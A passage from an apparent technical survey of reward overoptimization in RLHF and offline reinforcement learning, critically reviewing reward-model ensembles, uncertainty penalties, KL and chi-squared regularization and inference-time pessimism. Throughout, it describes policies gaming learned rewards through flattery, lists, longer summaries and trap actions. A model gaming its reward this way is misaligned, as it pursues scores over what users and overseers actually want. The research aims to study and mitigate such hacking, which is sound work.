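The normal formula can be very inaccurate when the scores are not normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at 0, the mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

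| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives a value far below the lowest score that any model assigned. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default, because small ensembles provide little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

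The minus sign in this derivation comes from choosing to guard against the worst case. Without the adversary, a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty gives β · log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed, so uncertainty raises the effective reward.

### The error that all members share

All of these rules have the same blind spot. Suppose member i of the ensemble gives a response the score

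R_i = r* + b + e_i

where r* is the response's true quality, b is the error that all members share, and e_i is that member's own error. Then

mean of R_i = r* + b + mean of e_i

variance of R_i = variance of e_i

minimum of R_i = r* + b + minimum of e_i

−β · log E[exp(−R_i/β)] = r* + b − β · log E[exp(−e_i/β)]

The shared error b cancels out of the variance, but every rule's result includes it in full, whatever the values of κ and β, because adding the same number to every member's score adds that number to the result.

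The term b includes rater error if all ensemble members learn from the same kind of raters. It also includes any estimation error the members share, for example because they learn from the same dataset or start from the same pretrained model.

More data can make the penalty less protective. In the flattery example, a 60% majority of raters' choices gives flattery a reward lead of 0.405. Suppose each member of a large ensemble learns from its own n comparisons of this kind, and fix the correct response's score at 0. The variance of the members' scores for flattery is then roughly 1/(0.24·n). With β = 0.2, the normal formula gives:

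| Comparisons per member | Penalty on flattery | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.417 | −0.011 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.395 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.404 |

With 25 comparisons, the penalty happens to cancel the raters' preference for flattery. With 10,000, the ensemble members have converged on the wrong ranking, so the penalty has almost vanished and the preference remains. In offline RL, by contrast, the penalty should shrink when new records bring the critic closer to the true value.

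Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. If the true quality rises by any amount h and every judge's error falls by h, all the scores stay the same. The scores would therefore be the same whether flattery really is better or every judge overrates it. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

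They also worked out how correlated errors affect an ensemble. If J judges have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent judges would. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores for a response, is σ²·(1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J, provided that no judge is consistently more generous than the others on a prompt.

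If four judges have independent errors, each with variance σ², their expected disagreement is 0.75σ² and the error of their average has a variance of 0.25σ². If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.56, disagreement falls to 0.33σ² while the variance of the average's error rises to 0.67σ², so the panel looks more certain even though it is less accurate. At that correlation, averaging four judges reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that number above 1.8.

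Afrin and Shihab found that a real panel of four judges had an effective size of about 1.5. This figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and random errors in that reference judge look like errors that the whole panel shares.

A second test used grade-school math problems with exact answers, so the reference contained no such errors. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem than the mean. The best single judge reached 7.5%. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from averaging their scores. Only 3% of the answers were correct, which made the test hard for any selection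 rule.

### Experiments without rater error

The strongest early results for ensembles come from a design that excludes rater error. Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In some runs they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

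With Best-of-N, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance led to no overoptimization up to N = 12,500. Using the mean led to some when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

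The variance among the five models suggests why the penalty worked. When PPO maximized the mean score under noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training, but with the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. The unpenalized policy was moving toward responses on which the models disagreed, which is the kind of error a variance penalty can detect.

Random label reversals weaken the gold model's preferences without reversing them, because on average 75% of the labels for a pair still favor the response the gold model prefers. The experiment therefore shows that ensembles can handle estimation error, including error from noisy labels, but it doesn't test them on raters who consistently prefer the wrong response, as in the flattery example.

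### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This produced 25 reward models for each task and model size, all about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs also worked better. On a summarization task with Best-of-N, the summaries they chose beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. This fits the algebra, since members that share a pretraining run have some errors in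 common that would otherwise differ.

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons also favored the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded several hacks unanimously. In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, so the raters showed no overall preference for them. The reward models apparently made the same mistake in generalizing from those data.

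In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. The raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization greatly exaggerated that preference. In the third task, the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source. The policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Such summaries are less likely to contradict the source but also less informative.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five reward models were trained only on short summaries and learned to add between 0.009 and 0.011 points per word. They score a 100-word summary at about 1 and a 1,000-word summary at between 9 and 11. The scores vary more for the long summary, but its lowest score is still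 far above the short one's highest.

### More confidence in the wrong answer

Some reward models estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. They treat a response as uncertain if its reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of other responses.

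To test this measure, they reversed a growing share of the labels in human preference datasets. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell again, because once most labels favored the worse response, the model became increasingly confident that the worse response was better. Consistent rater error affects an uncertainty measure in the same way. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models did not show this rise and fall, so in that test it failed to detect even the inconsistent labels.

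The new model still helped against reward hacking. Sun and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and had a language model compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 training steps. With the three ensemble rules, it peaked at 47.0% to 50.3% after 896 steps, so the ensembles delayed the decline without clearly raising the peak. With the new model and its penalty, it reached 54.7% after 960 steps.

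### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

If ensemble members extrapolate in the same way, a penalty could measure how unusual a response is instead of how much they disagree about it. The method that Yu and colleagues call caution does this for Best-of-N. It trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The predictor should do worse on unusual responses, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

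penalized score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Training the predictor requires no human judgments, but the predictor can't be too good, since one that reproduces the features of every response can't identify the unusual ones. In one comparison, a full-sized predictor matched the features more closely than a lightweight one but led to lower accuracy at N = 512 (80.2% compared with 82.2%). Accuracy also depended on the choice of features. Across penalty strengths, the highest accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with features from a randomly initialized network and 81.0% with the reward model's own features.

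In one example, the reward model ranked a long, detailed answer first among 1,000 answers to a math problem, even though it was wrong and ignored the required format. The uncertainty penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

Yu and colleagues also tried ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the smallest penalty. The table shows accuracy at N = 512 for a predictor trained only on grade-school math.

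| Test problems | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than choosing the one the reward model rated highest, even with the penalty applied. The penalty avoided most of the damage from a bad reward model, but it could not make the model's ratings useful on these problems.

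Caution can detect an error that all members of an ensemble share, as long as the error occurs in unusual responses. For example, a summary ten times the normal length would probably incur a large penalty. But if the language model already flatters users in 20% of its responses, the predictor will have trained on many examples of flattery and will reproduce their features well, so the penalty for flattery would be small. An unusually good correction might incur a large penalty.

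### Assuming that uncertainty marks the errors

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the link between uncertainty and error an explicit assumption. The expected gap between the learned reward and the true one is never larger than f(σ_m, σ_h), where σ_m measures disagreement among critics, σ_h measures disagreement among human annotators, and f increases with both. With the settings in the experiments, the method scores an action as

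μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the critics' average estimate.

In the main test, an agent moves through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and several traps that wrongly give 4 points. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent visited them 274 times. In a separate test, the baseline made 16.2 trap visits. Using only the critics' disagreement reduced this to 4, using only the annotators' reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about 0.

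Avoiding the traps may have kept Singha's agent from completing the task. In a comparison with the same baseline, its average true return was −4.0, the same return an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a reward of −0.1 per step and never reaching the goal.

The simulated annotators also make the assumption true by construction. According to the paper's formulas, each of the three reports the true reward plus random noise, so they are right on average. The third annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. Disagreement is therefore highest exactly where the reward is wrong. (Another passage describes the second annotator as partly fooled by the traps, but the formulas contain no such bias.)

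The assumption fails when annotators make the same mistake. If all three had given the trap 4 points and the critics had agreed, both uncertainties would have been zero and the trap would have kept its full value. To handle this case, f would have to be large even at zero uncertainty, but then low uncertainty would no longer indicate a reliable reward. Singha acknowledges that the method preserves systematic biases in human feedback.

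Dividing by uncertainty causes a further problem with reward models. Suppose response A has a score of 2 and no uncertainty, while B has a score of 3 and a total uncertainty of 1. Dividing each score by one plus its uncertainty gives 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so the safer response ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from both original scores doesn't change the comparisons the reward model predicts, but the division now gives −8 for A and −3.5 for B, so the uncertain response ranks higher. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty instead of dividing avoids this, because adding a constant to every score then doesn't change the ranking.

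### Critics that agree wrongly

Critics in an ensemble also share errors, which bootstrapping can create. In *GEM* (2026), an offline RL method, all critics in the ensemble learn from the same target, r + γ·V(s′), where V(s′) is a shared estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is too high, all the critics learn the same inflated value.

Suppose five critics value the double dose at 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2, and all of them value the normal dose correctly at 5. Their average for the double dose is 6. A common target based on the averages gives the kidney test a value of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 instead of the correct 4.95. The records contain many kidney tests, so every critic fits 5.94 closely. Because their estimates for the kidney test barely differ, an uncertainty penalty there would not detect the error.

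If each critic instead computed its target from its own estimates, the targets would be 8.91, 7.92, 6.93, 4.95 and 4.95. The critics would still disagree about the kidney test, so an uncertainty penalty could take effect. Using the critics' minimum estimate for each dose in the common target would also have worked here. The lowest estimate for the double dose is 2, so the target would use the normal dose. But this works only if at least one critic doesn't overrate the double dose.

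The earlier example with states A and B is more extreme, because each refit multiplied the critic's single weight by 1.98. If several critics with different starting weights shared the average target, they would all have the same weight after one refit. Their disagreement would then stay at zero while their error kept growing. If each critic had its own target, their disagreement would grow as fast as their errors.

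Separate targets don't make critics fully independent, since they still learn from the same records and usually have the same architecture. All five could overestimate the value of the double dose because they generalize in the same way from the normal dose. Unlike shared rater error, this mistake would disappear if the dataset included enough accurate records of double doses.

### Disagreement among raters

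An uncertainty penalty can also detect rater error if raters make different mistakes and training keeps their labels separate. In the earlier mixture, rested raters choose flattery 45% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. Reward models trained on the pooled labels all score flattery about 0.4 above the alternative. A model trained only on the rested raters' labels would score it 0.20 below, and one trained only on the strained raters' labels would score it 0.85 above. An ensemble of these two models would disagree about flattery however many labels each group supplied.

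The usual way of recording comparisons discards much of the information about how strong a preference is. Hahami and colleagues note that standard Bradley-Terry training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, a win for one response. They suggest training on the strength of the preference instead, with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

Raters may disagree about a joke or a political argument without anyone being wrong, and an uncertainty penalty would then push the policy toward bland answers. A misconception shared by every group of raters is more dangerous, because reward models trained separately on each group's labels all make the same error and the penalty is close to zero.

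## Keeping the policy close to its data

An ensemble penalty relies on disagreement between members, so it fails when they all make the same mistake. The main remedy in offline RL instead keeps the policy near the actions in the dataset, where the critic has learned from real outcomes.

### Behavior constraints and conservative critics

A behavior constraint limits the policy. BCQ and BEAR restrict which actions it may take, while methods such as TD3+BC charge it for moving away from the recorded actions:

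maximize: expected Q(s, a) − α · (distance from the behavior policy)

where α sets the price. A conservative critic changes the values instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, adds a training term that lowers the critic's estimates for actions the policy favors and raises them for recorded actions. In the medical example, this might lower the estimate for the undocumented double dose from 9 to 3. The normal dose, worth 5, would then look better, and the target for the kidney test would return to the correct 4.95. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group both approaches under pessimism because both penalize actions that lead outside the data.

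These remedies address overrated actions that the dataset lacks. They can't fix the errors in the combination-lock experiment, where the data covered every action. They also don't help if the hospital recorded patients' satisfaction instead of their health, because the policy could still choose whichever recorded treatment pleased patients most.

In RLHF, the KL penalty is the counterpart of a behavior constraint, and a reward model trained to score the policy's own responses low is the counterpart of a conservative critic. In offline RL, the behavior policy produced the dataset, so a learned policy that stays near the behavior policy also stays near the data. In RLHF, however, the responses that raters compared may come from models other than the reference policy, so a policy can stay close to the reference policy and still write responses unlike any that the raters saw.

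### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

Even when the reference policy wrote the compared responses, the KL penalty may let the policy move too far from it. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trace this to the logarithm in KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while the coverage coefficient C averages the ratio itself. C is the quantity to control because, as shown earlier, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most √(C·ε²).

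The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the reference policy gives some response once in a million times, and the new policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise matches the reference policy. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the ratio for that response is 10,000. C is therefore about 101, and the bound on the average error is about ten times as high as for the reference policy.

The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so a penalty on it limits C directly. With this penalty, the optimal policy is

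π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(r(x, y) − t, 0) / β

where t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows in proportion to how far a score exceeds the threshold, instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty can let a response become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. The chi-squared penalty allows a factor of 11 at most.

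Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a problem that has four possible responses. With 100 comparisons, it looks like this:

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

There is a 13% chance that no comparison includes either rare response. The data then fit the true rewards and the learned ones equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong set. No method can find the good rare response in that case, but a sensible one should still give the decent common response and earn about 0.5. The optimal policies under the two penalties do the following:

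| β | Rare bad response, KL | True reward, KL | Rare bad response, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.36 | 1.2% | 0.37 |

The same β doesn't make both penalties equally strict, so a fair comparison uses the best result from each. The KL penalty never does better than about 0.42, because a small β lets the policy shift toward the overrated response and a large β keeps too many of the common bad responses.

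With the KL penalty, more data reduces the shortfall only slowly if the rare responses become rarer as the dataset grows. In a two-prompt version of the example, Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, where n is the number of comparisons. With the chi-squared penalty, it shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons halves 1/log n and cuts 1/√n to a tenth.

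Their algorithm, χPO, applies this idea to DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons. DPO uses β·log(π/π_ref) as the implied reward of a response. χPO replaces it with

β · [π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)]

and limits how large the difference between two implied rewards can be. The new term supplies the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and then the policy no longer reveals what reward the response had.

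χPO comes with a guarantee that its shortfall against any other policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, and not on the coverage of every policy it might have chosen. Offline RL theorists regard this as the standard to meet. But the bound includes a factor of e raised to twice the reward range, which is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. It also assumes that the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward, so it covers only estimation error.

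Huang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a summarization dataset. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is smaller than the standard errors. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or β is too small. In this test, χPO mostly protected against bad settings and did little to raise the best result.

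### The supervised loss as a pessimist

An earlier proposal, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), came closer to a conservative critic. It started from a contest between the policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward model that fits the human comparisons well but scores the policy's responses as low as possible relative to some baseline responses. The policy then maximizes its reward under that model. The adversary can barely lower scores that the comparisons determine, but it can lower others without fitting the comparisons any worse, so the policy gains nothing from responses whose high scores lack support.

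Solving this contest directly would be impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the policy and the adversary can move in the opposite order without changing the solution. The problem then reduces to a simple training loss:

DPO loss + η · β · (average of −log π(y | x) over baseline responses)

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating examples, and η sets its weight. Other researchers were already adding such a term to DPO, and the proof gave a reason it might help.

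In a small example from the paper, three responses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a comparison in which the rater preferred the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of those two. It reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two, so a policy that gives the worthless third response half the time also minimizes the loss. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred response pushes the first response's probability to 100%.

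The proof requires the set of candidate reward models to be convex or nearly so. Roughly, a blend of two candidates must also be a candidate, which generally isn't true of neural networks of a fixed size. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* includes a counterexample in which the set lacks this property, built from the same four responses. If no comparison includes a rare response, the supervised loss is the same for both candidate reward models and can't prevent the wrong choice. So the guarantee holds for the original contest but may fail for the loss that developers would use.

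The supervised term can also reproduce rater error. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. In the flattery example, raters choose flattery over a correct answer 60% of the time, so 60% of the preferred responses flatter the user. Imitating the preferred responses would push a model's flattery rate from 20% toward 60%.

### Pessimism without training

The chi-squared penalty can also work at the moment of answering, without any change to the language model. Huang and colleagues, in the paper that analyzed Best-of-N, proposed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which samples from approximately the optimal policy under that penalty. For each prompt, it proceeds as follows:

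1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(score − t, 0)/β over these responses equals 1.
3. Go through a set of N responses one by one. Reject any that score below t, and accept each of the others with probability (score − t)/(R_max − t), where R_max is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted response. If none passes, return one more random draw.

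The algorithm stops at the first response that passes. A response with the maximum score always passes, but a good but lower-scoring one often comes up first.

In the earlier Best-of-N example, 10% of responses had a true quality of 0.9, and one in a thousand was a worthless trap with a score of 1. The rest were worth 0. With β = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.80, given enough samples to estimate it well. Good responses then pass about half the time, and traps always pass. Because good responses are 100 times as common as traps, the algorithm returns a good response 98% of the time and a trap 2%. It needs about 20 draws on average.

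InferenceTimePessimism achieves an average true quality of 0.88, slightly above the 0.85 that Best-of-N reaches at its best setting, N = 44. More important, its quality stays at 0.88 however large N becomes, while Best-of-N falls to 0.33 at N = 1,000. In InferenceTimePessimism, N determines only how accurately the algorithm samples from its intended policy, and β determines how cautious that policy is.

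Developers still have to choose β. With β at 0.001, the algorithm in this example returns traps 11% of the time and quality drops to 0.80. With β at 0.5, it gives so much probability to worthless responses that quality drops to 0.24. In theory, the algorithm matches the coverage lower bound up to a constant when β is about ε/√C, but developers usually know neither the reward model's error ε nor the coverage C.

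Matching the bound also takes more computation. If C and the reward range are moderate, InferenceTimePessimism needs on the order of 1/ε draws, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for well-tuned Best-of-N. With ε = 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 draws instead of 100, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε draws. Applying a KL penalty through the same accept-or-reject procedure would be much slower, since the number of draws grows exponentially in R_max/β.

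The experiments compared InferenceTimePessimism with Best-of-N on grade-school math (GSM8K), multiple-choice math and chemistry questions (MMLU), and harder math (MATH). Each cell in the table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for Best-of-N.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
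|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than Best-of-N in 8 of the 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues reported its best β but always ran Best-of-N with N = 8,192, which is probably too many draws for a weak reward model. The clearest gain was on grade-school math with OASST, the smallest reward model. With LLAMA-RM, there was little overoptimization to prevent, and pessimism made almost no difference.

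### When caution costs quality

If a reward model is reliable, a method that treats its highest scores with caution may miss the best response. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on how the scores are distributed for each prompt.

Hsu and colleagues use a number κ to measure how common high scores are. With scores between 0 and 1, the share of responses within a distance u of the top score is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 4, 56% of responses are within 0.1 of the top. If κ = 0.5, only 1% are. They call the first case heavy-tailed, which here means that high scores are plentiful. In that case, choosing the highest-scoring response gains little and can lose much if its score is wrong, so they recommend pessimism. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule may hardly ever select a high-scoring response, so they recommend a more aggressive rule.

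Best-of-Tails estimates κ from the top scores in each sample and adjusts a parameter between two extremes. A response's weight grows exponentially with its score at one extreme, as under a KL penalty, and linearly at the other, as under a chi-squared penalty. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 outweighs one that scores 0.5 by a factor of 148 under the exponential rule, 2.9 halfway between the extremes, and 1.8 under the linear rule.

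Hsu and colleagues increased N from 1 to 1,024 in experiments on the same three kinds of test questions and on a set of general instructions. Best-of-N eventually overoptimized, and its true reward fell. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline but leveled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached a higher true reward and also avoided the decline.

This supports the point that caution has a downside, but the comparison may overstate it. The formula that Hsu and colleagues give for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the threshold t. Without the threshold, a response that scores 0.5 keeps at least half the weight of one that scores 1, however small β is. The original algorithm can drop the lower-scoring response. If the experiments used the simplified formula, some of the early leveling off came from omitting the threshold.

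A second difficulty is that κ describes the learned scores, not their accuracy. In the trap example, the highest scores were rare because they were mistakes. A rule that optimizes more aggressively whenever high scores are rare could make such a case worse. The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

### Errors that the reference policy already makes

All these methods treat a response as risky when the new policy gives it much more often than the reference policy did. This works for traps but less well for flattery, because the reference policy in the example already flatters 20% of the time. A policy that always flatters makes those responses only five times as likely, so its C is 5, compared with 1,000 for a policy that returns only traps.

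A chi-squared penalty therefore does little against flattery. With a reward gap of 0.405, the optimal policies flatter this often:

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 100% |

At β = 0.05, the chi-squared policy never corrects the user, because the threshold t has risen above the score of a correct answer. A large enough β would keep flattery near 20% under either penalty, but it would also prevent the policy from learning most of what it could from the reward model, including whatever the raters got right.

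### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In one offline RL study, staying close to the data did protect against wrong rewards. Li and colleagues trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents on simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

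Many agents still learned to behave well. On some datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, an algorithm called ATAC trained on wrong rewards did better than both the policy that collected the data and plain imitation. In a few cases it did better than when it was trained on the true rewards. The robot also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with favorable data. In the Hopper data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so long recordings mostly show good hopping. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to whatever comes after the data run out, so it learns behavior that stays within the data for as long as possible, which here means not falling. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

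It can override even a reversed reward. Suppose every recorded step now has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99. Hopping forever gives a discounted total of −100. Falling after 10 steps gives only −9.6 up to that moment, so an agent that expected nothing afterward would fall as soon as possible. But if the algorithm values the unknown situation after a fall at −200, the total for falling is about −190, and hopping is the better choice.

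The effect depends on planning ahead. Copying recorded actions one at a time is not enough, because an action that appears in the data can still lead to a fall several steps later. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings that touched the lava ended early. An agent that imitated the data failed, while a pessimistic agent reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward.

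The algorithms differed in how robust they were to wrong rewards. ATAC and PSPI, which both have theoretical guarantees of pessimism, usually performed well when the data had the helpful pattern. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The rewards had little effect on a fifth method, the decision transformer, possibly because it predicts actions from past sequences and doesn't explicitly maximize reward.

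On Meta-World, recordings of successful attempts ended with a signal that the task was complete, while failed attempts ran until a time limit. Pessimistic algorithms treated success as a safe state that lasts forever and a timeout as leading to states outside the data. When trained with the wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation, even though the random and reversed rewards gave the long, failed attempts higher totals.

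The protection disappeared when the data lacked such a pattern. All HalfCheetah recordings have the same length, so length doesn't indicate how well the agent ran. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Datasets that mixed the behavior of many policies also gave less protection, because an agent could stay close to the data in many ways, some of them poor. Li and colleagues warn that collecting more varied data can therefore make an offline agent more sensitive to wrong rewards. Wider coverage raises how well an agent could perform with the true reward, but it also gives an agent with a wrong reward more behaviors to choose from.

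These results make the evidence for offline RL methods in general harder to interpret. Hopper and Walker2d are standard tests in the field, and a high score on them may come more from how the recordings end than from an accurate critic. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to tell these two causes apart.

### What remains when there is only one step

The survival instinct has little effect in single-response RLHF because the policy never reaches a later state where it could leave the data. It reduces to a preference for responses that the reference policy already gives.

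The earlier two-response example shows how much weaker this is. With β = 0.5, accurate scores raised the better response's share from 10% to 86%. If every score is zero, the KL-regularized policy reproduces the reference policy, and the share stays at 10%. If the scores are reversed, the share drops to 0.2%, because the problem has nothing to offset the wrong reward in the way the threat of falling did for Hopper.

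Staying close to the reference policy thus protects quality only to the extent that that policy's responses are good. Developers can improve those responses before RLHF, for instance by training on carefully chosen examples. This is the nearest equivalent to the favorable data in Li and colleagues' experiments. A language model trained offline on logs of long tasks might show more of the original effect if failed attempts ended early in those logs. Li and colleagues did not test language models, so this is a conjecture.

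### Can a cautious start make hacking worse?

Developers sometimes train a model on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue with reinforcement learning on fresh responses. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage makes the second stage less safe.

One study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. To measure reward hacking, it divided this score and the model's accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amounts by which the score exceeded accuracy over the run.

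| β | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking. They recommend keeping β below about 1.08, a limit they derive from a three-parameter curve fitted to these three points.

The evidence is weak. Three results would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The reward models were trained on comparisons of general chat responses, so their scores may have had little to do with mathematical correctness from the start. Besides affecting the offline stage, β also set the strength of the penalty during the later training, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious start caused the difference.

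The measure is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had risen more than the learned score relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless interpret the gap as a sign that the learned score was too high. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce numbers of that size, because the formula would then divide by roughly 0.0000001. The cumulative figure ignores negative gaps, so these negative values could have made the least conservative run look safest.

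Their explanation has problems too. They argue that a high β narrows the range of responses the model gives, which leaves the second stage of training with fewer ways to improve it. But the three models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of that range, before that stage began. The proof in their appendix also contradicts the argument, since it shows that entropy rises with β for a fixed reward. The reward models did disagree more on responses from the models trained with a higher β, even though those responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

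A fairer test would keep the second-stage penalty the same for every starting model, use reward models trained on comparisons of mathematical answers, and report accuracy and learned scores separately throughout the run.

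## Collecting new feedback and checking the policy during training

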